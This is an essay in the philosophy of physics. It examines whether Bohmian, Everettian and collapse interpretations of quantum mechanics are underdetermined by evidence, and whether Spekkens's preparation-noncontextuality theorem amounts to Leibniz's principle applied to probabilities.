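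Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì argued in 1992 that the standard guidance law is the simplest one with the right symmetries. It has the same form for all steadily moving observers and also works with time reversed. Deotto and Ghirardi found infinitely many rivals that also respect the symmetries of Newtonian physics, so the argument depends mostly on simplicity. Fankhauser and Dürr (2023), in *How (Not) to Understand Weak Measurements of Velocities*, doubt that mathematical simplicity is a sign of truth. They also ask why a theory meant to replace classical mechanics should have classical symmetries. The law with the spin term is another problem for the argument, since someone who starts from Dirac's equation could easily find it more natural than the standard law.

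Some Bohmians have hoped to observe the paths by weak measurement. An experimenter first measures each particle's position so gently that the reading hardly disturbs the particle and reveals very little, then measures the position precisely a moment later. She averages the first readings of all the particles that ended at one spot, then divides the distance from that average to the spot by the time between the measurements to get a velocity. In 2011 an experiment of this kind with photons produced curves that look like Bohm's paths. But Fankhauser and Dürr show that the average gives the particles' earlier position only if the standard law is true. If a rival law is true, the experimenter gets the same readings and draws the same curves, even though the particles took different paths.

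In an online discussion, the philosopher of physics Dustin Lazarovici (2015) traced the complaint about unobservable paths partly to "a positivist dogma". That is a fair answer to someone who thinks unobservable paths are meaningless, but it gives someone who accepts that there are paths no reason to believe in one set of them over another.

In a more promising reply, the physicist Antony Valentini suggests that systems tend towards equilibrium, as milk spreads through coffee, and that some particles from the early universe may never have reached it. If ρ differs from |ψ|², the extra flow is jρ/|ψ|², which need not have zero divergence, so different laws can predict different densities. Suppose that in a large batch of hydrogen atoms every electron started on the same side of the nucleus. By the standard law they would all stay there, but by the law with the spin term they would soon be on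 the other side. According to *The (un)detectability of trajectories in pilot-wave theory* (Fankhauser 2025), departures from equilibrium would make Bohm's theory testable and, with some caveats, allow signals faster than light. Such signals might also reveal the preferred frame.

Nobody has found such particles. If they exist, Bohm's theory is not empirically equivalent to Everett's, and step 1 of the arbitrariness argument is false. But a Bohmian who thinks that equilibrium holds everywhere cannot use Valentini's work to choose a guidance law.

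### Could Bohm's theory have come first?

James Cushing, a physicist and philosopher, argued in a 1994 book that physicists rejected Bohm's approach largely through historical accident. Louis de Broglie presented an early version in 1927 but gave it up after criticism. In 1932 von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to rule out any theory of this type. By the time Bohm's papers showed otherwise, a generation had learned quantum mechanics from Niels Bohr and Heisenberg. Cushing imagines a history in which de Broglie's idea wins early support. In that history, physicists learn that particles have definite paths and see little reason to give this up for a theory with the same predictions.

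Cushing's argument is stronger than the usual claim that social factors decide between theories when evidence can't, because he offers a specific alternative history that is plausible up to about 1930. But it doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary, because physicists had reasons for rejecting de Broglie's theory, even if some of those reasons were bad.

His imagined physicists would also have had to discover the next eighty years of physics. They might have done so using the wave alone, since most calculations don't involve the particles, but they would then have had to find out whether the particles were still consistent with the new physics.

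### Wallace's argument that there is no tie

David Wallace is a philosopher of physics who defends Everett's theory. In *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined by evidence* (2022), he points out that Bohm's theory and GRW's were built for a fixed number of slow particles. Most of the evidence for quantum mechanics comes from phenomena that require quantum field theory, which covers light and the creation and destruction of particles. Everett's followers can use field theory as it stands, because they add nothing to the equations. Their rivals have to add particles or collapses, and according to Wallace nobody has yet done this successfully for a realistic field theory.

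It is hard to find something for the extra guidance law to govern. In Bohm's original theory, a pointer is where its particles are. In field theory, particles are only an approximation, and which approximation works depends on the energy. At low energies physicists describe an atomic nucleus as protons and neutrons, but at high energies they need quarks and gluons. Even the mass and charge of the electron vary with the energy at which it interacts. If the guidance law refers to these approximate particles, it is no longer exact, and exactness was one of the main attractions of Bohm's theory. The law could instead refer to the exact quantities underneath, but nobody has shown that those quantities determine where pointers are. Wallace finds much the same difficulty in versions that replace particles with fields.

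Wallace's simplest example is the colour of the sky. Air scatters light roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth power of the wavelength, so blue light at 450 nanometres scatters (650/450)⁴ ≈ 4.4 times as strongly as red light at 650 nanometres. Physicists worked this out before quantum mechanics by treating molecules as tiny reflecting spheres. But molecules are not spheres, and Wallace argues that we need a quantum theory of light to calculate exactly how blue the sky is.

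Experiments with slow electrons often involve light too. In a two-slit experiment, for example, a phosphor screen typically flashes where each electron lands. Bohm's theory has to model the screen as well as the electron, because it gets its predictions from the positions of large objects. Maudlin introduces quantum theory with eight experiments on electrons, and Wallace concludes that Bohm's theory cannot yet reproduce any of them as described. Wallace allows that it probably can reproduce the original Stern–Gerlach experiment, in which silver atoms pile up on a plate until people can see them.

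### Replies to Wallace

The physicist Jean Bricmont has written that Bohmian models already obtain all the predictions of field theory. Wallace asks for one worked example, such as a calculation of how electrons and positrons scatter off each other that includes the first corrections field theory requires and follows the result to the detector. The request is reasonable, since Bohmians have done the equivalent for slow particles.

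The philosopher Craig Callender treats a theory's reach as one of several virtues, which a Bohmian may weigh against clarity and explanatory power. Wallace replies that a theory's failure to predict what people observe can't be weighed as the loss of one virtue among several. Newton's theory of gravity is simpler than Einstein's and matches its predictions for slow bodies in weak fields, but nobody considers the two theories equally good. Wallace seems right. Critics can object that Everett's theory has no good account of probability, since every outcome happens. But even if they are right, that doesn't give Bohm's theory any new predictions.

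Egg and Saatsi respond that physicists are still working on Bohmian and collapse versions of field theory, and that the problem remains to the extent that this work is viable. More recently, *Perspectives and quantum mechanics* argues that underdetermination still challenges realists. *Disentangling scientific realism from anti-exceptionalism* (2025) finds several levels of underdetermination and no scientific reason to choose at the first two. None of this provides the calculation that Wallace asked for, and *Another 100 Years of Quantum Interpretation?* reports that most work on Bohm and collapse still concerns slow particles.

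Fraser and Vickers give a better reply in *Knowledge of the Quantum Domain*. They argue that knowing Everett's theory is true requires being almost certain that no Bohmian or collapse version of field theory will ever work. They think such certainty would be rash, because simplified versions already exist and experts disagree about the prospects for full ones. Wallace could accept this, because his claim is that no rival currently matches the evidence, and people can fail to know that a theory is true even when no rival is equally well supported.

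Wallace's argument also does not rule out a cruder rival. Suppose somebody accepts field theory with all its branches, but adds that only one branch, chosen at random with the Born rule's probabilities, contains real tables and people. This theory makes the same predictions as Everett's, including those about the sky. Bohmians would reject it as inexact, because there is no exact point at which one branch becomes two, but the arbitrariness argument requires only that a rival have the same observable consequences. Like the rivals produced by Kukla's recipes, this one takes all its predictions from the theory it competes with, and anyone who rejects it for that reason has given up step 2, the claim that only observable consequences bear on truth.

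### Believing only what the accounts share

If nothing can settle the choice between rival accounts of quantum mechanics, Carl Hoefer would largely give up claims to know about the quantum world but keep those of chemistry and biology. Fraser and Vickers doubt that he can separate the two. Hoefer trusts claims about unobservable things when scientists can detect and manipulate those things in many independent ways, but physicists can do that with electrons too.

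Callender thinks a realist has to choose one account for its virtues. Fraser and Vickers answer that even if the virtues made Bohm's theory 50% probable and left 25% for each of the others, nobody would know that Bohm was right.

Their own proposal is to believe what all three accounts have in common. A person who doesn't know whether Alice drove to Durham or took the train can still know that she travelled there. Similarly, all three accounts imply that the electron in a hydrogen atom moves between separate energy levels. Level n has an energy of −13.6/n² electronvolts, so a drop from the second level to the first releases 10.2 electronvolts. Physicists can know this without knowing whether the electron has a definite position.

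Callender objects that the accounts agree on little beyond what people can observe. One of his examples is tunnelling, in which a particle sometimes passes through a barrier that should stop it. Textbooks describe an endless steady wave, part of which bounces back, but in Bohm's theory no particle guided by such a wave turns back. Fraser and Vickers reply that an endless wave is unrealistic. A short packet of waves splits in two at the barrier, and in Bohm's theory the particle's starting position determines whether it passes through or turns back. All three accounts therefore agree that the wave splits and that either result is possible.

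The accounts agree on far more than meter readings. They share the electron's mass, charge and spin, the energy levels of atoms, and how waves split and decohere, though in Bohm's theory the charge belongs less to the particle itself than to the way the wave guides it. They disagree about how many worlds there are, whether anything happens by chance, and whether electrons have paths.

Fraser and Vickers use the phrase "effective collapse" for what happens at the end of a measurement. It covers a real change in the wave, the discovery of which branch the particles occupy, and an observer's discovery of which branch she is in. These have little in common except that the observer can then ignore the other branches when making predictions, and van Fraassen could accept that much. Fraser and Vickers concede that the notion may have too little content to count as knowledge of anything unobservable.

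They also acknowledge that a fourth account, which nobody has thought of yet, might disagree with something the present three share. Agreement among the three is therefore a good reason for belief only if the truth is probably close to one of them.

Even the hydrogen example is weaker than it looks. Fraser and Vickers note that a perfectly isolated atom would not move between energy levels in this way. Atoms usually change levels by emitting or absorbing light, and if Wallace is right, neither Bohm's theory nor GRW's can yet describe that process.

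## Does quantum theory contradict Leibniz's principle?

Leibniz's principle counts against the standard form of Bohm's theory, because the particles could take different paths without anyone being able to tell. It may also be a problem for quantum theory more generally. In 2005 Spekkens proposed a condition on theories about what lies behind quantum statistics, and proved that no theory of the usual kind can meet it. He later described the condition as Leibniz's principle applied to probabilities.

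### Two ways to prepare an electron

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin for each of many electrons, and prepares the electron with its spin up for heads and down for tails. A colleague does the same with left and right. When somebody then measures an electron's spin along some direction, the chance of the answer "yes" is

(1 + cos θ) / 2

where θ is the angle between the prepared direction and the measured one. Opposite directions have opposite cosines, so each experimenter's electrons give "yes" half the time, whatever direction the other person measures. Nobody who receives the electrons without a record of the coin tosses can find out who sent them.

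Spekkens (2005), in *Contextuality for preparations, transformations, and unsharp measurements*, supposes that each electron has a real state λ, which may include things nobody knows about. A preparation procedure P gives each real state a probability μ_P(λ), and a measurement M then gives "yes" with a probability ξ_M(λ). The overall chance of "yes" is

Σ μ_P(λ) ξ_M(λ)

where the sum covers all the real states. He calls a theory of this form an ontological model. Two preparation procedures are equivalent if they give the same statistics for every possible measurement. A model is preparation noncontextual if equivalent procedures always have the same distribution μ. ("Context" is his word for any detail of a procedure that makes no difference to the statistics, such as whether the coin chose between up and down or between left and right.)

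Imagine a ball under one of four cups, where nobody can ever find out exactly which cup it is. "Up" means that the ball is equally likely to be under cup 1 or cup 2, and "down" means cup 3 or cup 4. "Left" means cup 1 or cup 3, and "right" means cup 2 or cup 4. A coin toss between up and down puts the ball under each cup with probability ¼, and so does a coin toss between left and right. Nobody can tell the two procedures apart because they do the same thing to the ball. Schmid, Selby and Spekkens (2023), in *Addressing some common objections to generalized noncontextuality*, think that models of this sort give compelling explanations because the models are noncontextual.

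### Six directions that do not fit

The cups can imitate three perpendicular pairs of directions, but quantum theory allows every direction in between. Physicists picture the states of an electron's spin as points on a sphere, called the Bloch sphere. A single measurement can always distinguish two states at opposite ends of a diameter.

Six states can be represented by points spaced 60 degrees apart around a great circle of the sphere. Three of them, a, b and c, lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and A, B and C lie opposite them. An experimenter can mix a and A, b and B, or c and C by tossing a coin to decide which state to prepare. She can also mix a, b and c, or A, B and C, by choosing among the three with equal chances. All five mixtures give the same statistics. In a measurement along a, for example, the chance of "yes" is 1 for a, ¼ for b and c, 0 for A, and ¾ for B and C. The mixture of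 a, b and c therefore gives "yes" with probability (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3, which is ½, and the other mixtures also give ½. The five mixtures agree in every other direction too, because in each one the arrows from the centre to the points cancel.

If the model is preparation noncontextual, all five mixtures must share one distribution, ν. Two facts about ontological models then lead to a contradiction.

- No real state can have a nonzero probability under both a and A. If one did, an electron in that state could have come from either, and no measurement could always tell a from A. The same goes for b and B, and for c and C.
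- The distribution for a mixture is the average of the distributions for its ingredients.

Pick any real state where ν is not zero. There ν is the average of μ_a and μ_A, and one of these is zero, so the other must be 2ν. Likewise, exactly one of μ_b and μ_B is 2ν, and exactly one of μ_c and μ_C. Let k be the number of a, b and c that have the value 2ν. The average for the mixture of a, b and c is then

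2kν / 3

and this has to equal ν, so k must be 1.5. But k is a whole number. There is therefore no real state where ν is not zero, which is impossible, because the electron must be in some real state.

The averaging rule is hard to deny, because anyone who rejects it has to say that tossing the coin affects the electron in some way besides determining how it is prepared. Recent papers classify the rule in different ways. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) calls it a "convexity-preserving" assumption and notes that physicists usually include it in the definition of noncontextuality. *All-vs-Nothing Operational Manifestation of Preparation Contextuality* (2026) treats it as a consequence of the structure of ontological models.

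*Warring Contextualities* (2026) extends the argument to every mixed state of a system like an electron's spin, including those that favour some direction. A state that favours a direction is a blend of the evenly balanced mixture and a state with one definite spin direction, and an experimenter can make the balanced part in any of the five ways.

### An older theorem about measurements

Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published a related theorem in 1967. It concerns models in which a measurement's result does not depend on which compatible measurements people make with it. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (Budroni, Cabello and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the theorem with nine measurements on a pair of particles, arranged in a three-by-three square. Each measurement gives +1 or −1. According to quantum theory, the three results in each row multiply to +1, as do those in each of the first two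 columns, but those in the last column multiply to −1. If every measurement in such a model had a result fixed in advance, the product of all nine would have to be both +1, counting by rows, and −1, counting by columns.

That argument assumes that the real state fixes each result. Spekkens points out that if the real state instead fixes only the chance of each result, a model can treat all equivalent measurements alike. The six-state proof never assumes that real states determine results, so dropping that assumption does not avoid its conclusion.

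### Is this still Leibniz's principle?

As Spekkens states it, Leibniz's principle concerns two situations that no observation could tell apart. Observations can distinguish electrons prepared in state a from electrons prepared in state b, because their statistics differ, and only the mixtures have the same statistics. Spekkens acknowledges that the principle has to be restated for states of knowledge. In the restated version, if someone who knows only the procedure should expect the same results from both mixtures, she should also have the same expectations about the real state.

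Someone can accept the original principle and reject this extension. Two school classes can have the same average height without having the same pupils. Spekkens could answer that it would be very surprising if the classes agreed on every possible average and still had different pupils. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on what would be surprising and does not follow from Leibniz's answer to Clarke.

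In *Unscrambling the omelette of causation and inference* (2020), Schmid, Selby and Spekkens also tried to derive noncontextuality from a more general principle, which they call Leibnizianity. It requires a model to represent two processes in the same way if people would draw the same inferences from them in every setting. They show that Leibnizianity implies noncontextuality, but leave open whether the converse holds. But Leibnizianity is about inferences, so someone who rejects the step from facts to knowledge will reject it too.

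Another objection is that the experimenters record every coin toss in their notebooks, so someone could tell the procedures apart by reading them. Schmid and colleagues reply that equivalence concerns only measurements on the electron, because the electron carries the influence of the preparation to the measuring device and the notebook does not. A physicist who includes the notebook in the model and then averages over its possible entries gets the same constraint on the electron as before.

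The reply saves the theorem but weakens the link to Leibniz. The notebook is like the shore from which people can see Clarke's ship move, and Leibniz counted that motion as real. Einstein's two closed rooms are a better precedent, because he treated them as equivalent even though anyone outside could see the difference. Physicists can apply the principle to part of the world this way if what happens in that part depends only on its own state.

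Soltani, Erba and colleagues (2025) study a broad class of theories in *Noncontextual ontological models of operational probabilistic theories*. They prove that the noncontextual models of such a theory correspond one to one with the models of a reduced theory, in which equivalent procedures count as the same procedure. A physicist might therefore treat the choice between the two coin tosses as surplus structure, as she would treat absolute velocity, and remove it. The six-state proof implies that the reduced version of quantum theory has no ontological model.

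### Rejecting the extended principle

The view that the wave function is real is incompatible with preparation noncontextuality, and showing this doesn't require the six-state proof. On this view a, A, b and B are four different real states. A coin toss between a and A never produces b or B, so the two mixtures have different distributions. Bohm's theory and GRW's both violate the condition for this reason. Everett's theory is harder to classify, because ontological models assume that each measurement has a single result. But it also treats different wave functions as different realities, so it too allows differences between mixtures that no measurement could reveal. The extended principle therefore doesn't help in choosing among the three theories.

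Spekkens thinks the phrase "quantum state" leads people to assume that such states are physical, which makes his condition look less plausible than it is. He takes seriously the alternative view that a quantum state describes what someone knows, as "up" does in the model with the cups. The six-state proof is a problem mainly for people who hold this view, because it rules out the most natural way to develop it.

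Other critics think the condition is weakly motivated. In *Commutativity, comeasurability, and contextuality in the Kochen-Specker arguments*, Hofer-Szabó (2020) discusses the version for measurements, which he calls "Spekkens' condition". He considers it reasonable, but thinks it arises because quantum theory uses one mathematical object for physically different measurements. If the theory represented them separately, he argues, nobody would see a puzzle. This seems hasty, because the statistics of the different measurements would still agree for every preparation, however physicists represented the measurements.

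### The charge of fine-tuning

Catani and Leifer (2020), in *A mathematical framework for operational fine tunings*, describe fine-tuning as the drawback of rejecting the condition. They call a property fine-tuned if it holds for the statistics but not for the underlying reality, so that it depends on the underlying quantities having just the right values. If two mixtures that no measurement can distinguish have different distributions over real states, those values must make the differences cancel in every measurement.

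The cancellation depends on the exact rule for probabilities. Suppose wave functions are real, but the odds of "yes" against "no" are the square of what quantum theory gives. For a spin 120 degrees from the measured direction, the odds would be 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 3. The mixture of a, b and c, measured along a, would then give "yes" with probability (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 40%. The mixture of A, B and C would give 60%, and each of the pairs would still give 50%, so anyone could tell the mixtures apart by measuring enough electrons.

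Catani and Leifer find the same pattern elsewhere, for example in the instantaneous influences between distant particles in Bohm's theory, which nobody can use to send a signal in equilibrium. They distinguish this operational fine-tuning, which requires no assumption about what causes what, from the causal fine-tuning that Christopher Wood and Spekkens described in 2015. In causal fine-tuning, a cause has an effect but leaves no statistical trace, as if a drug raised blood pressure in one way and lowered it by exactly the same amount in another.

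They call fine-tuned properties conspiratorial, and write that accepting features of nature that nobody can use or experience "denies the core idea of science". This is too strong, because Newton's mechanics had such a feature, absolute velocity, and was still good science. Someone who believes that wave functions are real can also say that nothing here is delicately balanced, because a single law, the Born rule, guarantees that all the mixtures match. Spekkens's side can answer that the law itself is then suspicious, since it happens to hide exactly the differences that the theory posits.

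Physicists who give up absolute velocity can switch to Galilean spacetime, but the six-state proof shows that quantum theory has no noncontextual ontological model. If Leibniz's principle is an inference to the best explanation, it has little force against treating wave functions as real until someone finds another kind of explanation.

### Looking for another kind of explanation

Spekkens hopes to find a theory that explains quantum statistics by causes and treats equivalent procedures alike. In his article on Leibniz's principle, he points out that noncontextuality is only one of the theorem's premises, and he would rather give up another, the framework of ontological models. Schmid and colleagues propose to change what counts as a cause or as a rational inference. They compare this to non-Euclidean geometry, where the words "point" and "line" remain but have new meanings. The resulting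 theory would probably not use ordinary probabilities over real states.

They offer a mathematical form for such a theory and some requirements it should meet, but not the theory itself. Møller-Nielsen objected to denying absolute velocity without offering a replacement, and the same objection applies here because it is unclear what an electron would be like if this approach succeeded.

A less drastic option is to drop a single premise of the framework, such as the assumption, listed by Catani and Leifer, that an electron's real state does not depend on which measurement somebody will make later. Physicists usually defend this assumption by saying that causes cannot act backwards in time. Without it, the six-state proof fails, because the distributions for a and A would have to be separate only when somebody will measure along a, and those for b and B only when somebody will measure along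 b. But few physicists would accept influences from the future to save Leibniz's principle, and escaping one proof does not guarantee that a satisfactory model exists.

### Valentini's way out

Valentini's version of Bohm's theory allows a different answer, that the statistics match because a physical process has brought particles into quantum equilibrium. *Beyond the Quantum* (2010) describes a computer simulation of particles in a two-dimensional box, guided by a wave made of 16 standing waves. The particles started out of equilibrium and rapidly approached it.

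*Hidden Variables and the Large-Scale Structure of Spacetime* explains that measurements out of equilibrium disagree with quantum theory. Mixtures that are equivalent in quantum theory could then give different results, so a difference between their real states would be detectable in principle. *Inflationary Cosmology as a Probe of Primordial Quantum Mechanics* (2008) treats the impossibility of faster-than-light signals in the same way. The nonlocal effects cancel only in equilibrium, much as a gas at a uniform temperature can't drive an engine.

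This answers the charge of fine-tuning if relaxation happens. *Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (2026) reports two doubts about the proof that it does. Aurélien Drezet argues that the averaging techniques in the proof cannot establish relaxation, and he and Callender both object that nobody has shown that the system keeps moving towards equilibrium. The 2008 paper says that the usual caveats about initial conditions apply, as they do in the physics of heat. The simulation suggests only that relaxation is common for some starting points.

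Spekkens prefers Valentini's programme to standard Bohmian mechanics, although he is not enthusiastic about its prospects. He thinks its supporters should give it up if future evidence does not distinguish the different versions of the theory. This condition is stricter than his own statement of Leibniz's principle, in which the theory itself determines what is detectable. Valentini's theory implies that out-of-equilibrium particles would reveal the differences, so it satisfies the principle even if no such particles have survived, though the lack of evidence would still be a reason to doubt the theory.

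### Which measurements count?

Valentini's proposal shows that whether two preparations are equivalent depends on which measurements are possible. Schmid and colleagues discuss a classical case that seems to violate noncontextuality. A gas starts in the left or right half of a box, and somebody removes the partition so that it fills the whole box. The final temperature and pressure are the same either way, but the exact positions and velocities of the molecules differ. Newton's physics allows someone to measure every position and velocity and work out where the gas started. The two preparations are therefore not equivalent, even if nobody ever builds an instrument that can do this.

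Spekkens's definition requires agreement on every measurement the theory allows. Gitton and Woods (2022), in *On the system loophole of generalized noncontextuality*, argue that this involves an unstated choice, because two procedures are indistinguishable only relative to some set of operations. They think physicists should say which set they mean. If someone adds a measurement that distinguishes the mixture of a and A from the mixture of b and B, a noncontextual model no longer has to give the two mixtures the same distribution, and the contradiction may disappear. Researchers do choose different sets. *Dissipation of Spekkens' Generalised Contextuality under Decoherence* (2026), for example, counts preparations within a limited set of procedures as equivalent if they agree on the measurements in that set.

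For a theorem about quantum theory, most of this choice follows from the theory. It implies that the statistics for an electron's spin along three perpendicular directions determine the statistics for every other measurement on that spin. Physicists still have to decide to treat the spin alone as the system and exclude the notebook.

Experimenters who want to test whether nature is noncontextual can't assume that quantum theory is correct. They also never prepare exactly the states they intended, so two real mixtures never match perfectly. One remedy is to calculate the results that slightly noisier mixtures of the actual preparations would give, and choose mixtures whose results match exactly. Experimenters can then compare the results with limits that any noncontextual model must satisfy. *Operational Discriminability* (2026) derives such limits from just four preparations that form the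 same mixture in two ways.

To check that a set of measurements is complete, experimenters carry out many different measurements and see whether the results of a few predict all the rest. If those few fail to predict the result of a new measurement, the set was incomplete. Schmid and colleagues call the possibility of a missing measurement the most significant loophole in these tests, and no number of failed attempts to find such a measurement can close the loophole completely.
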